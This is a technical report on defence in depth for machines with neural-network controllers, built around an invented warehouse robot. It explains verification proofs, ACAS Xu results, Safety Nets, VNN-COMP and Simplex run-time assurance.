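# Layered safety for machines with verified neural networks: proofs, guards, emergency stops and backup sensors

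## The parts of a layered safety system

A layered safety system protects people from a dangerous machine by several separate means, so that an injury happens only when more than one of them fails. A factory robot may have a fence around it, a switch that cuts its power when someone opens the fence, a sensor that stops it when something comes close, and a red button that anyone who sees danger can press to stop it. Engineers have built machines this way for decades. More recently, some robots, vehicles and aircraft systems have begun to use neural networks for part of their control. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights that its developers tuned on examples, whereas older controllers follow rules that people wrote.

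Engineers cannot test a machine's neural network on every possible input, but for some networks they have proved mathematically that the output stays within a stated limit for every input in a stated set. In this report, a "verified network" is one with such a proof. The proof covers only the network's output for those inputs, so the machine can still run somebody over when the network satisfies the proved property.

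### A warehouse robot and its vocabulary

The example throughout is an invented warehouse robot, a wheeled platform that carries pallets along a fenced aisle at up to 2 metres per second. People enter through one gate, which has an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when the gate opens. A perception network uses each image from a forward-facing camera to estimate the distance to the nearest obstacle. A much smaller control network turns that estimate and the current speed into a speed command. Only the control network is verified. Its developers have proved that it commands a stop for every estimate of 3.5 metres or less and every speed up to 2 metres per second.

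Conventional protection surrounds the two networks. A monitor, a short ordinary program, checks that the robot still has room to brake. If that room is about to run out, the monitor switches control to a fallback controller, in this case a braking routine. Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. A laser scanner at shin height triggers a protective stop, which is a stop that a safety device starts automatically. An emergency stop is similar, but a person starts it by pressing a button. The fence is a guard, which from here on always means a physical barrier.

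| Layer | What it senses | What it can do | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control network with its proof | The distance estimate and the current speed | Command a stop | A correct estimate; the same weights on the robot as in the proof |
| Monitor and fallback controller | The same distance estimate; wheel speed | Override the network and brake | A correct estimate; a correct figure for braking distance; the brakes |
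| Safety laser scanner | Anything that crosses its beam within 1.8 metres | Cut the drive and brake | A clean window; a field long enough for the speed and load; the brakes |
| Emergency-stop buttons | Nothing: a person does the sensing | Cut the drive and brake | Somebody who notices in time and can reach a button; the brakes |
| Fence and interlocked gate | Whether the gate is open | Keep people out; stop the robot when the gate opens | People who use the gate properly; a sound switch; the brakes |

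The last column is easy to leave incomplete. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, describe several chemical companies' studies of relief valves, which open to let excess pressure out of a vessel. The relief valve failed with a probability between 0.001 and 0.02. The isolating valve next to it was mistakenly shut, despite a tag certifying that it was open, with a probability of about 0.01 to 0.04. They conclude that a layer has to include everything that can disable it, including bypasses and human errors. For the robot, this includes the brakes and the override key that a technician uses during repairs. The brakes appear in four of the five rows, so one worn lining could weaken four layers together (a common-cause failure).

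The meaning of "hazard" varies between fields. The machinery standard ISO 12100, as quoted by the engineering firm Warren Forensics, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and risk as the combination of the harm's probability and severity. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, reserve "hazard" for a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. Under the machinery definition, the moving robot is a hazard even in an empty aisle, while under theirs, the hazard would begin when the robot heads for someone. The machinery definition suits the robot better because the fence guards against a danger that is always present.

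The *Glossary* of Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering reference work, defines a safety function as one whose failure can immediately increase risk. Stopping when the gate opens is a safety function, but choosing the quickest route is not. Each time a protective layer has to act is called a demand on that layer. The layer is meant to bring the machine to a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without causing harm. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a failed train that comes to a halt. The robot's safe state is just as easy to reach, since it can stand still with the brakes on, but an aircraft in flight has no safe state this simple.

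Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, safety components can be hardware or software. The regulation describes them as parts that the product does not need in order to function, or that ordinary parts could replace. A robot with a failed scanner can therefore move pallets as well as before. Unless a self-check or periodic test reveals the fault, it goes unnoticed until the scanner is needed and does not work.

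### Where defence in depth comes from

Engineers call layered safety defence in depth, a phrase they borrowed from the military. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Defense in Depth*, NRC historian Thomas Wellock traces the idea to the French and German armies of the First World War, which replaced a single front line with deep systems of connected trenches. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, by Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016), dates the military idea much earlier and finds that nuclear regulators have never defined the term consistently. The wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, had "lines of defense" that ran from sealed fuel rods and shielding walls to a "last ditch" device that would have destroyed the reactor to save its operators. Wellock finds that the phrase was apparently first applied to nuclear work in 1958, in connection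 with Hanford's plutonium extraction. In 1965 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress.

By the 1990s the idea had a standard form. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency set it out in *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) as five levels: sound design that prevents abnormal operation, control systems that catch it, safety systems for the accidents that designers foresaw, management of severe accidents, and emergency response outside the plant. The group put prevention first because a plant generally performs worse once it has left its normal state, which makes later measures less predictable. It also called the independence of the levels a key element, and warned that a fire, flood or earthquake could impair several of them at once.

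Chemical plants developed a similar structure with different parts. *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), a handbook from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), lists among the usual layers the process design, the control system, automatic safety systems, dikes and blast walls, relief valves and human intervention. People used to argue about how many layers were enough, and according to CCPS, the loudest or most persistent person occasionally decided. Companies developed layer of protection analysis during the 1990s to settle the question with order-of-magnitude calculations instead. The method counts only independent protection layers. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) defines one as a device, system or action that can prevent a scenario from reaching its undesired consequence, regardless of what started the scenario or what the other layers do.

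### One missed person

A technician goes in through the gate to free a jammed pallet, and the interlock stops the robot when the gate opens. A colleague then assumes the aisle is empty, shuts the gate and presses reset. The interlock detects only the gate's position, so it lets the robot move while the technician is still inside.

A robot is moving down an aisle at 2 metres per second. A technician in grey overalls is kneeling 4 metres ahead against grey racking, but the perception network returns a distance of 12 metres, which is the distance to the end wall. The control network therefore keeps the speed at 2 metres per second. An engineer replaying the log would find that the verified property held at every step, because the proof covers only estimates of 3.5 metres or less.

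The monitor has the next chance. Its arithmetic is simple. The brakes take 2 metres per second off the speed every second, so from full speed the robot needs

v² / 2a = 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 metre,

plus another 0.4 metres that it covers during a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. The monitor compares those 1.4 metres with the distance ahead, and it takes the distance ahead from the same perception network. With 12 metres apparently in hand, it leaves the command alone.

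Bloomfield and Rushby describe this problem for self-driving cars (they call the software checks "guards"). If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian is also missing from the model of the surroundings that the main controller and the guard share, so safety depends entirely on the emergency backup. One remedy they discuss is to give the guard its own sensors, or a cruder kind of perception that detects objects without classifying them and draws a generous box around each. They think this should improve safety, but warn that it is hard to provide credible assurance for the cruder perception and to manage two differing models of the same scene without false alarms.

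The scanner uses no camera image. After 1.1 seconds it detects the technician's knees inside its 1.8-metre field, cuts the drive and applies the brakes. On a dry floor, the robot travels 0.4 metres before the brakes engage and another 1 metre while braking, so it stops 40 centimetres short of him. If a film of oil halved the braking, the robot would need 2.4 metres to stop and would hit him at about 1.1 metres per second. A dry floor is therefore part of the robot's operating domain, the stated conditions in which its makers intend it to work and their evidence holds.

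The emergency stop could come before or after the scanner. Once the robot is 4 metres away, the colleague at the gate has 1.3 seconds to notice, reach the button and press it. The same colleague had pressed reset. Bridges and colleagues, two of whom were originators of layer of protection analysis, allow an analyst to count any one work group only once in a scenario, so her check of the aisle and her use of the emergency stop could not count as two layers.

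Real robots raise the same questions about how the parts are connected. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, added a separate stop function to a four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. Its rule is that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. They proved that the function's decision-making obeys this rule, verified its integration with the rest of the software, and tested the whole system in simulation and in the laboratory. They did not set out to verify the processing of sensor data, the underlying messaging software, or the safety of the complete system. In their simulation, the navigation software and the stop function read the same stream of laser scans, so a fault in that stream could cause errors in both. The rule also specifies when the robot must stop but does not guarantee that it will halt before reaching the obstacle.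 With the warehouse robot's brakes, even a robot that reacted instantly could halt within 5 centimetres only if it were travelling below about 0.45 metres per second.

### Preventing, interrupting and keeping apart

The layers around the robot protect against dangerous commands in different ways. The proof shows that the control network cannot issue such a command for the stated inputs. The monitor, the scanner and the emergency stop interrupt a command that has already been issued. The fence keeps people out of the robot's reach but does not affect the command. An interlocked gate combines a barrier with a stop. The switch maker IDEC, summarising ISO 12100, similarly distinguishes safeguarding by isolation from safeguarding by a stop. It classes the emergency stop separately, as a complementary measure used in addition to the safeguards.

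Prevention does little good when the input is wrong, as in the technician's case. Interruption can cope with a wrong input if it has its own sensor, but it needs distance, time and working brakes, and it tends to be crude. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the main controller of a self-driving car may have to give up a safe and optimal manoeuvre because it would set off a more sensitive emergency system. They therefore want designers to develop the layers together, even though the safety argument depends on the differences between them.

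Keeping people and machines apart can remove the need for sophisticated perception. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a shuttle bus, which has to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles on a road but needs no sophisticated perception on a dedicated, isolated track. Confining the machine can also achieve separation. A conventional navigation system can keep a drone within a permitted block of airspace whatever its learned controller commands, and they note that "virtual cages" of this kind would suit many robots. In the warehouse, a fence that truly kept everyone out would make the camera's mistakes about people harmless, but somebody has to go in to free jammed pallets, which is why the technician was inside.

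### Safety cases and assurance credit

The usual document for deciding whether these layers are enough is a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby describe its general form as a hierarchy of claims, in which evidence supports the small claims at the bottom and an argument leads from them to one large claim at the top. For the robot, the top claim might be that it will injure someone less than once in 1,000 years of operation in a dry, fenced aisle. The claims below it would be that the scanner detects a shin at 1.8 metres, that the brakes halt a full load within a metre, and that the control network commands a stop when the estimate is short. The proof is excellent evidence for the last of these claims but is irrelevant to the other two.

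Assurance credit is the share of the required risk reduction that a safety case attributes to one layer. Suppose the robot would injure someone once a year without protection, and the layers together must reduce that to once in 1,000 years. One team might credit the scanner with a factor of 100 and the gate with 10, and give the verified network no credit. Another might credit the network with the factor of 10 and leave out the gate. Either way, the factors multiply to 1,000, provided the layers fail independently of one another. Crediting the network can therefore allow a team to remove a physical gate. Bloomfield and Rushby place whole systems on a spectrum, from safety cases that give learned components no credit to cases that give them full credit. How far a proof should move a case along this spectrum is disputed.

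Bridges and colleagues assign no risk reduction to a conventional layer if its owner does not maintain it well enough to achieve that reduction. The IAEA group held that having several elements of defence does not justify continuing to operate when one of them is missing.

A layer can also be useful even if it counts for very little in the safety argument. Bloomfield and Rushby describe nuclear plants as usually having a control system, a limitation system that keeps the plant within a safe envelope while it keeps running, and a shutdown system. The safety argument rests on the shutdown system. The limitation system is still useful because it almost certainly reduces the demands on the shutdown system, and an emergency shutdown is disruptive and expensive. The robot's control network may play a similar role. On an ordinary day, the camera is right and the network halts the robot 2.1 metres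 from a person, so the scanner, with its 1.8-metre field, is not triggered. On the day of the jammed pallet, the scanner stopped the robot, even though the proof held throughout.

Wallace, Fleming and Afzali (2018), in *Risk Informed and Performance Based Evaluation of Defense-in-depth*, quote the NRC's statement of the defense-in-depth philosophy, which rules out relying exclusively on any single layer, however robust. A mathematical proof is about as robust as a claim about software can be, but the rule still applies to it. This raises the question of what a proof about the network and the other layers add to each other.

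## What proofs about a neural network establish

A proof about a neural network treats the network as a mathematical function. The function f takes a list of numbers x, such as a distance and a speed, and returns other numbers, such as a command. Whoever wants a proof chooses a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and then has to show that

for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

For the warehouse robot's control network, the input set X contains every combination of a distance estimate from 0 to 3.5 metres and a speed from 0 to 2 metres per second. The output set Y contains only the command for zero speed. Neither set describes the brakes, so the proof holds whether or not the robot has working brakes.

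### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a robot has to creep past a gate. A toy network sets its speed, in metres per second, from its position x along a 1-metre stretch of aisle with the gate at the midpoint:

speed = 0.2 + ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x), for x from 0 to 1.

Many neural networks consist largely of weighted sums and rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. The task is to prove that the speed never exceeds 1.0.

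The method that needs the least computation passes a range of values through the network one step at a time. As x runs from 0 to 1, x − 0.5 runs from −0.5 to 0.5, so the first ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 0.5. The second ReLU has the same output range. Adding both to 0.2 gives a speed between 0.2 and 1.2, which doesn't prove that the speed stays within the limit of 1.0.

No position produces a speed of 1.2, because both ReLUs would have to return 0.5 and they do so at opposite ends of the stretch. The method included 1.2 because it treated the two ReLUs as unrelated, although both depend on the same x. The computed range is called an over-approximation because it contains every real output and some impossible ones. Such a method is sound, because if the wider range is within the limit then the real outputs are too, but it is incomplete, because it can fail to prove something true.

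Splitting the stretch at x = 0.5 fixes the problem. In the first half the first ReLU always returns 0 and the second returns between 0 and 0.5, so the speed lies between 0.2 and 0.7. In the second half the second ReLU returns 0 and the first returns between 0 and 0.5, so the range is the same. The two halves cover every position, so the speed never exceeds 0.7 and the limit holds.

Branch and bound automates this. A program computes a bound and, if the bound is too loose to decide the question, splits the problem and bounds each part. Given enough time, a complete method always finishes with either a proof or a counterexample. If the limit had been 0.6, for example, x = 0 would have been a counterexample, because it gives a speed of 0.7. Running time can be a problem because each ReLU can be active or inactive, so a network with n of them may need as many as 2ⁿ cases. The toy network has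 at most four cases, but a network with 300 ReLUs could have about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Better bounds reduce the need to split. For x between 0 and 1, the first ReLU never exceeds 0.5x and the second never exceeds 0.5(1 − x). Adding these gives

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.5x + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.7.

The x cancels, and the limit follows without any splitting. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won this year's verification competition, combines linear bounds of this general kind with branch and bound, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

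### ACAS Xu and its ten properties

Much of this field's history concerns ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers worked out the best advice in advance for a great many situations and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

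Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the intruder, its bearing and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks is in use.

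*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a tool that could prove properties of these networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. Earlier dedicated tools had handled a single layer of 10 to 20 nodes. The paper also showed that proving such properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the property, and if none exists, the property holds. It writes the network's weighted sums as linear equations, which the standard simplex algorithm can solve. It first allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input, then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only after five repairs. Often, only about a tenth of the ReLUs needed splitting.

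Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, and six held on every network they applied to. Proving one of these six for a single network took 50 hours. Property 1, which limits the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is distant and slow, held on 41 networks, and the tool timed out on the other 4. It also timed out on property 7, which covers nearly the whole operating range.

Two properties failed. Property 8 requires a network that has just advised a weak left turn to either repeat that advice or report clear of conflict when the vertical separation is large. Reluplex found an input where the network disagreed with the original table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network, which would change its weights and require earlier proofs about it to be redone. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks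 are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the property needed changing rather than the networks.

Even a proved property can guarantee very little. Property 3 covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, with speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. It requires only that "clear of conflict" is not the best-scoring advisory, and it held on all 42 networks tested. But at those speeds the two aircraft close at about 1,940 feet per second, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn would move the aircraft sideways by only about 25 feet in one second, and a near mid-air collision is anything within 500 feet. The property is still worth proving, since telling an aircraft in that position that it is clear would be absurd, but a network could satisfy it and start every turn too late to avoid the intruder.

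### From a single output to a whole encounter

Each of the ten properties concerns a single evaluation of a network. In flight, the network's advice changes where the aircraft is a second later, and the new position becomes part of the next input. Showing that the system avoids collisions requires analysing the networks and the aircraft's motion together, which is called closed-loop verification.

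Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted this for the prototype's full operating range. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every advisory exactly and at once, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed. A real system would face harder conditions, so it should at least be safe under these.

The analysis worked backwards from all the possible near-collisions, divided into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, it calculated where the two aircraft must have been one second earlier, then ran the networks to check whether the advice at that point would have led to the near-collision. It repeated this, second by second, until either no earlier position was left or it reached a starting point more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) from the intruder, outside the system's range.

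Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings to fixed steps before each run of a network to keep the number of cases finite. They found collisions in less than a minute of calculation. The rounding might have caused these collisions, so they replayed the starting positions on the original system, and the aircraft still collided.

In one encounter, a fast intruder approaches from outside the networks' range. The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft is slow and they still collide. In a second, more worrying encounter, an intruder is overtaking from behind and the aircraft is already moving out of its path when the system orders a turn back into the intruder's path. In a third, which lasts 159 seconds, the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder's bearing passes directly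 behind the aircraft, and its numerical value jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the root cause.

None of these encounters contradicts the earlier proofs, because the proved properties cover only parts of the input space and an aircraft can enter states outside them. Property 3 covers a 300-foot band out of 60,760 feet, and only for head-on encounters at high speed. A sequence of advisories can also end badly even when each one looks reasonable on its own.

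Simulation would have been a poor way to find some of these cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, each batch averaged about 17 collisions. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and converged, the average was 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million encounters. The backward search found a collision of that kind at an aircraft speed of 964 feet per second, while the fastest one found in 150 million simulations was at 343 feet per second.

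They also proved that, for a narrower range of the aircraft's own speed, between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the system with rounding had no collisions under the same assumptions. Because those assumptions were generous, the collisions are more damning: the system failed even under favourable conditions. The assumptions also weaken the proof, which does not extend to noisy sensors, a turning intruder or the original networks without rounding. Both results concern early prototype networks, not the system that aviation bodies later standardised.

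There are other ways to verify a closed loop. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, a 2025 review by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, compares the main families of methods. The table gives the review's ratings in words.

| Method | What it can deliver | How well it scales | Does it handle a feedback loop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a set of inputs through the network | A disproof, and some proofs | Well | No |
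| Encode the network as an optimisation problem | A proof or a disproof | Poorly | No |
| Search for counterexamples | A disproof only | Very well | No |
| Push a set through the network and machine for several steps | A disproof, and some proofs | Moderately | Usually for a limited number of steps |
| Find a barrier or Lyapunov function | A disproof, and some proofs | Moderately | Yes |
| Model checking, which explores the system's possible states | A proof or a disproof | Very poorly | Yes |

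A barrier function is a formula that separates a machine's safe states from its unsafe ones and is used to prove that the machine never moves from a safe state to an unsafe one. A Lyapunov function is used to prove that the machine settles towards a target. Both proofs can cover unlimited time, but Fink and colleagues describe finding valid functions for large networks as an active research problem. They conclude that no single method covers every use.

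The robot's developers would face the same choice. To prove that the robot stops before it reaches a person, they would need a model of its brakes, its load and the floor in addition to the control network.

### Safety Nets: correcting the network with a table

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center take a different approach to the same aircraft problem in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). They find every point on a grid where a network is wrong and store the right answer there, rather than trying to prove that the network is right everywhere.

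The method starts from a complete table of advisories, one for each point on a grid of possible situations. Its developers train the networks on the whole table. Developers usually hold some data back to test how a network handles new cases, but here the aim is to memorise a known table. They then run each network on every grid point and, wherever its answer differs from the table, store the correct advisory in a much smaller lookup table. In use, a checking routine returns the stored advisory if the current situation is in the smaller table, and the network's advisory if it is not.

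The combined system therefore agrees with the original table at every grid point, however bad the network is, although a worse network needs a longer correction table. The team built Safety Nets for two simplified open-source systems, one that advises on turns and one that advises on climbs and descents.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
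| Average share of points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

(A MiB is slightly more than a million bytes.) Both would fit on current aircraft hardware, which the team says has hundreds of megabytes of memory. Both are also fast enough, since each answer took less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation and the system needs one per second.

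The method has not yet been shown to save memory at full scale. Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with a table that needs at least 4 GiB, but that table describes a much fuller system. For example, their horizontal version fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the standard allows speeds from 0 to about 1,013. A plain array with one byte for the advisory at each grid point would take only about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, which is less than either Safety Net. The team estimates that a more compact format would bring the vertical system down to about 20 MiB. They also say that a Safety Net for the full system would be considerably larger than theirs, and they present the work as a demonstration of the method.

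The guarantee also applies only at the grid points. A real intruder is almost never exactly on one, so the system moves each situation to the nearest point and looks up the answer there. The horizontal grid has adjacent points at 48,000 and 56,000 feet, and its bearings are 9 degrees apart. An intruder at 51,900 feet gets the advice for 48,000. With the original tables, advice between points came from interpolation, so a Safety Net can match the table at every grid point and still give different advice between them.

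An earlier Safety Net, which Damour and colleagues published in 2021, covered fewer situations than the 2026 version but had a stronger guarantee for each. According to Christensen and colleagues, the 2021 team divided the space of situations into 304,000 boxes and used verification tools to check each network's possible outputs throughout a box. They put any box they could not confirm into the correction table. The guarantee therefore covered the continuous space between grid points. But it covered only one pair of speeds and only aircraft at the same altitude, and the networks alone took up between 122 and 218 megabytes.

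Both versions take the original table as the definition of correct behaviour, so if the table's advice leads to a collision, a perfect Safety Net's advice will too. The next step would be a closed-loop proof, and the 2026 design may suit one well because it already rounds its inputs. Bak and Tran had to add rounding to the prototype before they could analyse it. When they tried their method on the prototype's networks at two fixed speeds close to those of the horizontal system, the proof took about a minute.

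### How large a network the tools can handle

The annual competition, VNN-COMP, gives the best picture of what researchers are now attempting. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In 2025, eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, eleven teams competed on 30 sets, which contained 3,618 problems in total.

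The competition's benchmarks still include the ACAS Xu networks, each with about 13,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The 186 ACAS Xu problems have an average time limit of less than 2 minutes, whereas Reluplex once needed 50 hours for one property of one network. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier named VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters and takes 150,000 input numbers. However, anyone can propose a benchmark, so its inclusion does not mean that a tool has proved anything about it. Fink and colleagues say, more cautiously, that the best tools have proved properties of networks with up to tens of thousands of ReLUs.

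The properties proved about large networks also tend to be modest. Fink and colleagues note that most tools restrict X to small changes around one fixed input. The competition's problems about whole control systems use much smaller networks. Ladner and colleagues list one about the stability of a controller with 275 parameters and a set about safety certificates for controllers with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

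The models that now control some robots are far larger. OpenVLA, which Kim, Pertsch and colleagues released in 2024, operates robot arms from camera images and written instructions, and has 7 billion parameters. That is about 50 times as many as VGGNet16 and roughly half a million times as many as one ACAS Xu network. OpenVLA uses transformers, a type of network common in language models. The competition includes transformers that classify images, but they have fewer than 80,000 parameters.

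For verification, the number of inputs can matter more than the number of parameters. Bak and Tran's method only has to run the network, so it works for a network of any size or type, as long as it has few enough inputs to list every combination of their rounded values. The Safety Net's sweep has the same advantage. The sweep suits a control network that receives a distance and a speed, but not one that receives a camera image, which has far too many pixels.

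Another option is to accept a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, which some tools produce by sampling a network's behaviour. This scales better, but the probability depends on how the inputs were sampled. The sample may not include, for example, a technician in grey overalls kneeling in front of grey racking.

Verifying only a small part of the machine may be the most practical approach, as the warehouse robot's developers did with the control network. This keeps the proof manageable but does not rule out mistakes by the perception network.

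### Images, rounding and unexpected inputs

To verify the perception network, the developers would first have had to write down what to prove, and a bigger computer would not have helped with that. "If there is a person 4 metres ahead, the estimate is at most 4 metres" is clear in English, but a verifier needs the "if" part as a set of pixel values. Nobody has a formula that picks out exactly the images that contain a person. The aircraft researchers did not have this problem because their inputs were distances, angles and speeds, and they had a table of correct answers.

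Even simpler properties take work to specify. Fink and colleagues describe how process engineers, control engineers, safety engineers and specialists in formal proof use different concepts and often misunderstand each other when they write a specification. They recommend turning a safety requirement into a control specification and then a formal property, and repeating the process until all three match. This helps with a rule such as "the temperature must never go above 60 °C", but it doesn't produce a formula that defines a pedestrian.

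For images, researchers usually prove local robustness, meaning that the network's answer stays the same when every pixel of a given image is allowed to vary slightly. Katz and colleagues did the equivalent for one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary inputs. At one of them, they proved that no change of up to 0.025 in the inputs altered the advisory, but found a change of at most 0.05 that did. Such proofs rule out some errors caused by small input changes, but they don't show that the original answer is correct. If the perception network returns 12 metres for the image of the kneeling technician, a robustness proof around that image would show only that the network also returns about 12 metres for slightly altered versions of it.

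A more ambitious reply uses a second network to describe the images. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a generator produces camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance. The verifier analyses the generator joined to the network that examines the images, so X consists of just 5 numbers, one of which is the distance. This gives "a vehicle at 4 metres" a precise meaning. But the proof applies only to images the generator can produce, and somebody still has to show that these include the images a real camera will capture. If the generator cannot produce images of grey overalls against grey racking, for example, the proof does not cover them.

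Most proofs treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer stores each number to limited precision and rounds after nearly every operation. The order in which it adds numbers can also change the last digits of the result. A property proved for exact arithmetic can therefore fail in the program that runs on the machine, especially when an output lies very close to a limit.

The verifier also rounds its calculations. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic in Reluplex for speed, and they say their safeguards do not guarantee a sound result. Rounding also complicates scoring in the competition. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample if it came within a small tolerance of breaking the property, so two tools could in principle give opposite answers and both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required the input to satisfy the original conditions exactly. They still gave full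 points if the output was within 0.0001 of breaking the property, but no longer treated such a result as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the answer in borderline cases still depends on the software that runs the network.

The simplest remedy for rounding error is to prove a stricter limit than necessary. The toy network's speed never exceeds 0.7, which is 0.3 below the limit, and ordinary rounding error in such a small calculation is millions of times smaller than that margin. Some tools also account for rounding in their bounds. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, does so when it runs on an ordinary processor. Methods that just run the network avoid much of the problem, provided they use the same arithmetic as the machine. The German team did its checks on a workstation, so an airline supplier would want to repeat them on the aircraft's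 own computer, where the network might choose differently between two nearly tied advisories.

A verifier can also have ordinary bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer, deducts 150 for a wrong one, and includes problems designed to catch unsound tools. This year's runner-up, vibecheck, was written in two months with an AI coding assistant. Its placing suggests it is capable, but for a safety case it would be sensible to have a second, independently written verifier confirm the result.

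A proof does not cover inputs outside X. Suppose the warehouse robot rolls down a ramp at 2.3 metres per second. The proof covers speeds only up to 2, so the network might command anything. The developers could enlarge X to include every speed that the sensor can report, which is feasible with two inputs. They could also add a check that hands control to the fallback controller whenever an input falls outside the intended range. Bak and Tran suggest a similar repair for the intruder that arrived from beyond the system's range. They would extend the range so that the turn can begin earlier, which would probably mean retraining the networks.

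These repairs work only when the machine can detect that an input is unusual. The mistaken 12-metre estimate in the technician's case would pass a range check, because 12 metres is a normal reading in a long aisle. The developers could prove further properties about estimates of that size, such as a limit on speed, but a robot that stopped at every 12-metre estimate would also stop in clear aisles and could not deliver its pallets.

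## What proofs about a monitor and its fallback establish

In run-time assurance, the proof shows that the rest of the system keeps the machine safe whatever command the network issues, so nobody has to decide which of the network's inputs the proof should cover. The best-known run-time assurance design is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed it for trying out new controllers on safety-critical machines and for updating control software as it runs. They have since applied it to neural networks.

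### How the Simplex architecture works

A Simplex system has a main controller, a fallback controller and a decision rule. The main controller performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. The fallback is simple enough for its designers to prove what it will do. The monitor applies the decision rule many times a second to determine which controller drives the machine. The fallback need not be able to do the main controller's job. The warehouse robot's braking routine, for example, cannot deliver a pallet. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this asymmetry as fundamental to Simplex.

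The monitor has to act before it is too late for the fallback to help. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no braking can prevent the crash. The decision rule therefore uses a smaller set of states than "everything short of a collision". (A state is the list of numbers that describes the machine at one moment, such as its speed and the distance ahead.) This smaller set, the recoverable set, has two properties:

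- it contains no collisions;
- if the fallback takes over anywhere in the set, the machine stays in the set.

Before the main controller's command reaches the motors, the monitor computes where the machine could be by the next check. If every possible position is in the recoverable set, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

Safety follows by induction. Suppose the machine is in the recoverable set now. If the monitor lets the command through, it has verified that the machine will still be in the set at the next check. If the fallback takes over, the second property guarantees the same. This reasoning applies at every later check, so a machine that starts in the set never leaves it and, because the set contains no collisions, never collides.

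A proof about the monitor and its fallback does not depend on how the main controller works. The proof is no harder for a network with 7 billion parameters than for one with 70, and developers can retrain the network without redoing the proof. Hobbs and colleagues count both as advantages over verifying the controller itself. They also say that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

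### A switching rule for the warehouse robot

The robot's fallback is full braking. *Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, uses the same fallback for a small rover. Its recoverable set consists of the states in which the braking distance, v²/2b, is less than the distance to the nearest obstacle, where v is the speed and b is the braking rate. At full speed, the warehouse robot travels 1.4 metres while reacting and braking, as before.

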